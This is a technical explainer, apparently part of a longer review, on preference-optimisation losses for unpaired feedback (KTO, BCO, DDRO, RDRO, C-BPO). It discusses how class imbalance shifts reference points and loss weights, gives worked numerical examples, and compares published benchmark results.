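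The evidence for giving successes extra weight is mixed. In one comparison from *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 percent on seven mathematics tests, against 46.4 for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. It scored higher on four tests and lower on three. The reason for its gains is also unclear. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that the extra weight is mathematically equivalent to adding a term that makes the model imitate its older responses. The benefit may come from keeping the model near its starting point, and a separate term could then provide it without favouring either class.

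### How much the good answers add

In Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, the model being trained generated the correct solutions itself, so it could already produce them. Answers from people or a stronger model can include content that the model being trained could not already produce.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested the effect of such quality differences. They collected five responses to each prompt from several sources, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on different combinations. The scores are percentages on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length and averaged over three runs.

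| Preferred response | Rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Second best | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| Second worst | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

The model scored 12.7 before DPO. On UltraFeedback, using a much better rejected response lowered the score by 2.9 points, while using a much worse preferred response lowered it by 10.7. Plain SFT on the best responses scored 35.8, and adding rejected responses from the model itself raised the score only to 37.6.

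This supports the view that most of the learning comes from good responses when they are better than the model's own. It is only indirect evidence about KTO with unequal classes, because the team varied the quality of the paired responses but not their number.

When the model already answers well, extra desirable examples can be redundant. Le Roux and colleagues kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. After several rounds of training, accuracy on GSM8K was 79.6 percent, compared with 75.4 percent with ordinary random sampling. The technique helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where the model solved few problems and, they wrote, "every positive example counts".

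The robot experiment by Abdolmaleki and colleagues fits the same pattern. The recordings already contained plenty of good behaviour. Compared with simply imitating all the recordings, adding the good labels raised the average reward by only 2 points, while adding the bad labels raised it by 53.

*Orca-Math* (2024) offers some evidence from using KTO to train a small language model on school mathematics. The training data combined solutions from a stronger teacher model with the small model's own attempts. Removing the small model's correct solutions while keeping the teacher's lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 2.27 points, or about 30 of its 1,319 problems. So a model's own correct answers can be useful even alongside a teacher's, perhaps because they show methods the teacher didn't use.

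In another test, the team dropped about 80,000 questions that the small model had answered correctly on all four attempts. The team had needed to create artificial wrong answers for these questions. KTO's accuracy rose by 0.17 points after that round but was 1.43 points lower after a further round of training on data cut in the same way. Dropping the questions removed both desirable and undesirable examples, so the test can't separate the effects of losing each. It does suggest that examples of problems the model always solves add little at first, whatever their label.

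A developer can check which situation applies before paying for more labels. As Jindal and colleagues did on their test sets, the developer can have a judge compare a sample of the desirable and undesirable responses with the current model's answers to the same prompts. If the desirable responses win by a wide margin, losing them is likely to be harmful. If they only tie, the model can already write answers of that quality, and it may be better to spend the money on new examples of its current mistakes, as long as enough desirable examples remain to keep KTO stable.

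## How unequal classes distort the reference point, and the proposed repairs

Loss weights can balance the two classes only if the reference point isn't skewed towards either one. How much an example affects training depends on how far its implied reward is from that point. If the reference point moves towards the larger class, the smaller class is further from it, on the flat part of the curve, so its examples have less influence than their weights should give them.

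### A reference point halfway between the classes

Jung and colleagues proposed a new reference point as part of Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which they published in April 2024 and revised for the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). BCO treats the implied reward as the score of a classifier that has to tell desirable examples from undesirable ones. Its loss is:

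desirable example: −log σ( β · (r − δ) )

undesirable example: −log σ( β · (δ − r) )

Here δ replaces KTO's z0. The logarithm changes each example's gradient weight to β(1 − σ), where σ is the logistic value in the loss. As in KTO, the weight shrinks once an example is well on the right side of the reference point. On the wrong side, it grows towards its maximum, whereas KTO's weight shrinks there too.

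The choice of δ comes from a comparison with DPO. Suppose a prompt has a preferred response with reward r_w and a rejected one with reward r_l. BCO's losses on the two responses add up to:

log( 1 + e^(−β(r_w − r_l)) + e^(−β(r_w − δ)) + e^(β(r_l − δ)) )

DPO's loss on the pair has only the first two terms inside the logarithm. BCO's two extra terms are always positive, so its loss is an upper bound on DPO's. Jung and colleagues wanted this bound to be as tight as possible, and they proved that the sum of the extra terms is smallest when δ is halfway between r_w and r_l. With rewards of −2 and −6 and β = 1, the extra terms add up to 7.4 if δ is zero and to 0.27 if δ is −4.

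KTO couldn't use −4, because it replaces negative estimates with zero. The 2025 revision of the BCO paper criticises this step and shows KTO's reference point collapsing to zero during training.

A single labelled response has no partner, so BCO uses the midpoint between the two class averages instead:

δ = ½ · (average reward of desirable examples + average reward of undesirable examples)

A moving average over recent batches keeps δ from jumping around.

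In the 2024 version, the team tested this on StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B with preference pairs from Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. On Anthropic-HH, KTO raised the win rate only about half as much as DPO. BCO's loss without the midpoint also did worse than DPO. Adding the midpoint helped with both models on both datasets, and BCO with the midpoint beat DPO in two of the four combinations. Because preference pairs always give equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, these results support the midpoint in general but don't test how well it handles imbalance.

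### How a pooled average drifts

As Jung and colleagues define BCO, δ is the average of the two classes' average rewards, so each class has equal weight however many examples it has. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, argue that an average over all the rewards drifts towards those of the larger class, and they attribute this flaw to BCO. Their criticism applies only to BCO implementations that pool a batch's rewards before averaging. It also applies to the diffusion version of KTO from Jindal's team, which uses the average reward of each batch.

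With one desirable example at a reward of +1 and ten undesirable examples at −1, the pooled average is (1 − 10)/11 = −0.82, while the average of the class averages is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The table gives the push of a single example at β = 1. The last two rows show KTO's curve with the same reference points, although KTO itself could not use −0.82 because it floors the reference point at zero.

| | Pooled average | Average of class averages |
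|---|---|---|
| Reference point | −0.82 | 0 |
| Distance of the desirable reward | 1.82 | 1 |
| Distance of each undesirable reward | 0.18 | 1 |
| BCO: push of the desirable example | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| BCO: push of each undesirable example | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| KTO's curve: push of the desirable example | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| KTO's curve: push of each undesirable example | 0.25 | 0.20 |

With the pooled average of −0.82 as the reference point, each of the ten undesirable examples pushes 3.3 times as hard as the one desirable example under BCO's loss. Giving the desirable example a weight of 10 would make the class totals equal if the reference point were zero, but at −0.82 the undesirable class would still have 3.3 times the total push. The desirable example is learned equally well in both cases, and it loses influence only because the reference point has moved away from it.

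The distortion grows as training separates the classes. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, the desirable average is ten times as far from the pooled average as the undesirable average is, however wide the gap between the two classes' averages. The next table shows BCO's push at wider gaps.

| Gap between class averages | Desirable, pooled | Undesirable, pooled | Either class, separate averages |
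|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.007 |

At a gap of 10, an undesirable example has about 2,500 times as much influence on training as a desirable one. With ten desirable examples for every undesirable one, the ratio reverses and the undesirable examples have little influence.

Ma and colleagues keep a moving average for each class and set the reference point halfway between the two. They need moving averages because a small batch may contain only one class, and the software must then reuse an earlier average for the other. Separating the averages removes the drift, but the average for a rare class is still noisy because it may be out of date or based on very few examples.

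### What the ablation can show

Ma and colleagues test their method, C-BPO, on personalization, where a model learns to write like one particular person. They label that person's past texts desirable and other people's texts undesirable, even though many of the undesirable texts are good. C-BPO subtracts an estimate of the overlap between the two sets from the undesirable loss, to avoid training the model away from what everyone's writing has in common.

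C-BPO beat KTO and BCO on all five writing tasks. On scientific abstracts, it scored 0.398 on a measure of word overlap with the person's real text, compared with 0.373 for BCO and 0.370 for KTO. But these runs used equal numbers of desirable and undesirable texts. In that case, a pooled average and separate averages are nearly the same, so the lead probably comes more from the overlap correction than from how the averages are computed.

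A smaller experiment, on the 40 users with the longest histories, did vary the class ratio, using 0.5, 1 or 1.5 undesirable texts per desirable one. Without separate moving averages, performance dropped noticeably when the numbers were unequal. With 1.5 undesirable texts per desirable one and little of the user's own text, it fell below plain SFT on that text. Separate moving averages made the results much less sensitive to the ratio, as did having plenty of the user's text.

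This supports the repair but doesn't separate its effect from that of smoothing. Separate moving averages smooth the reference point over time and also keep the larger class from dominating it. At these ratios, smoothing could account for much of the benefit, because with a gap of 2 between the class averages, a pooled average at 1:1.5 gives an undesirable example only 1.3 times the push of a desirable one. Comparing pooled and separate moving averages at 1:10 would be far more informative.

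Extra undesirable data also didn't always help, even with separate averages. When the team used less than about half of a user's history, training at a 1:1.5 ratio of desirable to undesirable examples gave worse results than training at 1:1. The larger undesirable set helped only once there was enough desirable text to learn from.

### KTO's own estimate

The class ratio can affect KTO's z0 through the mismatched responses, even though z0 isn't an average of the rewards. What follows is inferred from how KTO calculates z0, not measured.

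Suppose training has made the policy less likely to produce the style of the undesirable responses and more likely to produce the style of the desirable ones, whatever the prompt. After an unrelated prompt, undesirable responses might then have an average log ratio of −0.5 and desirable responses +0.5.

| Class ratio | Average of mismatched pairs | z0 after the floor at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | −0.41 | 0 |
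| 1:1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:1 | +0.41 | 0.41 |

Batches of mostly undesirable examples would therefore tend to push the estimate down to its minimum, while batches of mostly desirable examples could raise it. When most examples are undesirable, mismatched pairs can understate how far the policy has moved, since much of the change may come from making bad responses unlikely everywhere.

The floor on z0 partly protects scarce desirable examples, but not scarce undesirable ones. With rewards of +1 and −1, β = 1 and z0 at zero, desirable and undesirable examples each have a push of 0.20. If z0 rises to 0.41, the push grows to 0.23 for a desirable example and shrinks to 0.16 for an undesirable one. A developer with ten desirable examples for every undesirable one would then need a somewhat higher λ_U than one set from the counts alone. The shift may be smaller in practice, because an undesirable example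 always belongs to the batch that sets its reference point. In a microbatch of four with three desirable responses, the average would be only 0.25.

KTO's worst failure, the collapse that Guo's team saw, happened with scarce desirable examples. The floor at zero should have prevented this kind of drift in z0 there, so drift is an unlikely cause. But the floor may have made recovery harder. If the rewards of both classes fall, say to −8 for desirable examples and −12 for undesirable ones, z0 stays at zero. At β = 1, a desirable example's weight in the gradient is then about 0.1 percent of its starting value. A reference point at the midpoint, −10, would raise it to 42 percent.

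But if every reward falls by another 50, BCO's midpoint falls by 50 too, and each example's push on the policy stays the same. The loss therefore doesn't stop the policy from making all the rated responses less likely together, which is the weakness of DPO that Guo's team designed PRO to fix. BCO's reference point can help a model keep learning to tell good responses from bad ones, but it doesn't keep the model near its starting point.

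The order of the data also affects the estimate of z0. For losses that use this estimate, Hugging Face requires sequential sampling, which takes examples in the order the dataset lists them. If a developer stores all the desirable examples first and doesn't shuffle the file, whole batches will come from one class, and the estimate will swing when the class changes, even if the two classes are the same size.

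### Dropping the estimate

TRL's KTO software offers a second loss, the unpaired version of APO-zero, that does without the estimate. It amounts to fixing z0 at zero:

desirable example: 1 − σ(βr)

undesirable example: σ(βr)

Class counts no longer affect the reference point. Training also needs no mismatched pairs, so it works with one example per microbatch and with randomly ordered data. Each class's total still depends on its count, so a developer with a 1:10 ratio has as much reason to reweight as with ordinary KTO.

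If the inference about KTO's floor is right, APO-zero should have little effect when undesirable examples dominate, because z0 would be near zero anyway. It should have more effect when desirable examples dominate.

Hugging Face recommends the loss when the desirable responses are better than what the model would normally write. Raising their probability is then useful in itself, even if part of the rise comes from a general change in the model. When the responses are no better than the model's own, KTO's moving reference point has an advantage because it discounts such general changes. Removing the z0 estimate can also hurt performance, as it did in the Zephyr runs by KTO's developers. But those runs used balanced data, so there was little imbalance to distort the estimate.

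### When the classes come from different prompts

Neither a better reference point nor class-wide weights help if desirable and undesirable examples answer different kinds of prompt. Suppose a dataset has 900 desirable and 100 undesirable examples for writing prompts, and 100 desirable and 900 undesirable examples for mathematics prompts. Each class has 1,000 examples in total, so with equal weights the effective ratio is already 1. Raising λ_D would worsen the imbalance for writing, and raising λ_U would worsen it for mathematics.

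The 2024 version of BCO corrects for this with a weight on each undesirable example:

w(x) = p⁺(x) / p⁻(x)

Here p⁺(x) and p⁻(x) are the shares of prompts like x in the desirable and undesirable classes. Bad essays get a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and bad mathematical answers get 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The table shows the total weight of each group.

| | Good essays | Bad essays | Good mathematics | Bad mathematics |
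|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| BCO's correction | 900 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversed correction | 100 | 100 | 900 | 900 |

BCO's correction balances desirable and undesirable examples within each subject, but it gives mathematics, where the model needs the most help, only a tenth of the total weight. The reversed correction reweights the desirable examples instead, which emphasizes mathematics. When Jung and colleagues tried both on three datasets, the reversed version did best of all on one and worse than no correction on another, so they kept the original.

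Either correction leaves training dependent on a few examples. Here, the 1,000 weighted undesirable examples have an effective sample size of only 123, because the 100 bad essays carry most of the weight. The formula also assumes that the two classes differ only in their mix of prompts. This would be false if, for instance, users who give thumbs-down to essays ask for different kinds of essays than users who give thumbs-up.

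Real prompts don't come sorted into two subjects, so the team trained a small classifier to predict from a prompt's text whether its example is desirable. The weight is then:

w(x) = P(desirable | x) / P(undesirable | x)

This shortcut is valid only if the classifier learns from equal numbers of both classes. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, a classifier trained on all the data predicts "undesirable" for most prompts, and every weight is ten times too small. To correct this, a developer can train the classifier on an equal sample from each class or multiply the weights by the number of undesirable examples divided by the number of desirable ones.

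### Evidence for the prompt correction

Jung and colleagues first tested the correction on deliberately uneven data. Most desirable examples answered prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and most undesirable ones answered prompts from FLAN, a collection of language tasks. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of response, KTO and uncorrected BCO made StableLM worse on FLAN prompts than it had been after SFT, which is the harm expected from the example of writing and mathematics. BCO with the correction still improved the model.

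The second test was meant to resemble real feedback. The team took responses from UltraFeedback, one chatbot at a time, and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. The scores came from GPT-4, not from users. Question-answering and FLAN prompts had far fewer thumbs-up than conversational ones, a mismatch that came from the scores and was not imposed by the team. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that StableLM won against responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

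| Version of BCO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Classifier loss alone | 12.18 |
| With the midpoint reference point | 13.75 |
| With the prompt correction | 14.84 |
| With both | 16.16 |

The correction also helped in the team's other tests of this kind, which covered two base models and the responses of three chatbots. KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of the three datasets. The size of the correction's gain depends on estimating the weights well. Averaging eight classifiers gave the 16.16 percent win rate, while a single classifier gave 14.60 percent, less than a point above BCO with no correction.

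The ACL version dropped the prompt correction but kept the classifier loss and the midpoint. In it, Jung and colleagues report results on par with DPO on paired data and consistent improvements for four base models across three datasets. One of these tests used five-point ratings of responses to real users' queries, which are closer to product feedback than the earlier simulation was. These results support only the classifier loss and the midpoint.

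The correction is still available in TRL's version of BCO. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, recommends the correction when the prompts of the two classes differ a lot. By default, TRL keeps every weight between 0.5 and 10, which prevents extreme weights but also weakens the correction. In the example, bad mathematical answers would get a weight of 0.5 instead of 1/9, for a total of 450 against 100 for good ones. The ratio of good to bad answers in mathematics would improve only from 1:9 to an effective 1:4.5. A developer with such lopsided data would have to lower the minimum weight to balance the classes.

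### Methods that average each class separately

Other researchers have built the balance between classes into the loss itself. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, train the policy to match the distribution of desirable responses. Their method, DDRO, estimates how much more common a response is among undesirable examples than among desirable ones. It minimises:

average over desirable examples of log(1 + g) + average over undesirable examples of log(1 + 1/g)

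where g = (π_ref/π − t) / (1 − t)

The number t is the probability that the reference model's response to a prompt is desirable. Because the loss averages each class before adding the two, 100 desirable examples have the same total weight as 10,000 undesirable ones. This has the same effect as choosing loss weights that give an effective ratio of 1.

The class sizes affect how accurate DDRO can be. Higuchi and Suzuki proved an upper bound on its error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller class's size. With 100 desirable examples, collecting ten times as many undesirable ones hardly improves the bound. They proved it for a loss that was unstable in training, so their experiments used a version that compresses large values to avoid sudden jumps.

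DDRO doesn't solve the problem of different prompts either, because it assumes t is the same for every prompt. If the examples reflect how well the model does, t would be 0.9 for writing and 0.1 for mathematics, so a single value of 0.5 would be wrong for both.

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, changed the ratio to one that can't grow without limit. Their method, RDRO, also averages the classes separately. The average push per example is:

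desirable: 1 − (1 + α) · σ(r)

undesirable: (1 − α) · σ(r)

Here α has the same meaning as DDRO's t. At the start of training, when r is zero, both expressions equal (1 − α)/2, so the classes are balanced regardless of their counts. The push on desirable responses reaches zero once the policy makes a response 1/α times as likely as the reference model does, and it reverses beyond that point, whereas KTO's push fades but never reverses.

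The team sets α to the desirable share of the dataset, which makes sense if the dataset reflects how often the reference model succeeds. If half of the model's responses are good but a developer discards 90 percent of the desirable examples, α falls from 1/2 to 1/11. Good responses could then become 11 times as likely instead of twice as likely. This error may not be serious, because results changed little across values of α in the team's tests. The team acknowledges that using one α for all prompts is a limitation and suggests estimating it for each prompt with a small model.

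Takahashi and colleagues compared the three methods on two datasets. UF-G, a version of UltraFeedback with one response per prompt, has 6,088 desirable and 9,644 undesirable examples, a ratio of about 1:1.6. The other dataset, kto-mix-14k, has equal numbers of each. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| Training data | Test | KTO | DDRO | RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G | AlpacaEval 2 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 |
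| UF-G | BIG-Bench Hard | 19.0 | 61.5 | 70.1 |
| kto-mix-14k | AlpacaEval 2 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| kto-mix-14k | BIG-Bench Hard | 66.8 | 69.9 | 69.4 |

KTO's score of 19.0 on BIG-Bench Hard is unusually low, since on balanced data KTO came within about three points of the other methods. The smaller Llama model showed a milder drop, scoring 43.8 percent after training on UF-G, compared with 53.8 percent on kto-mix-14k. The small Qwen model showed no such drop.

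Takahashi and colleagues suggest that UF-G is harder because each prompt has only one response. The class ratio is another possible explanation. They list no loss weights for KTO, and with TRL's defaults it would have trained on UF-G at an effective ratio of 0.63, while DDRO and RDRO balance the classes automatically. In the Zephyr runs by KTO's developers, an effective ratio of 0.5 sharply lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score. Rerunning KTO on UF-G with a λ_D of 1.58, which makes the effective ratio 1, would show how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the missing weight.
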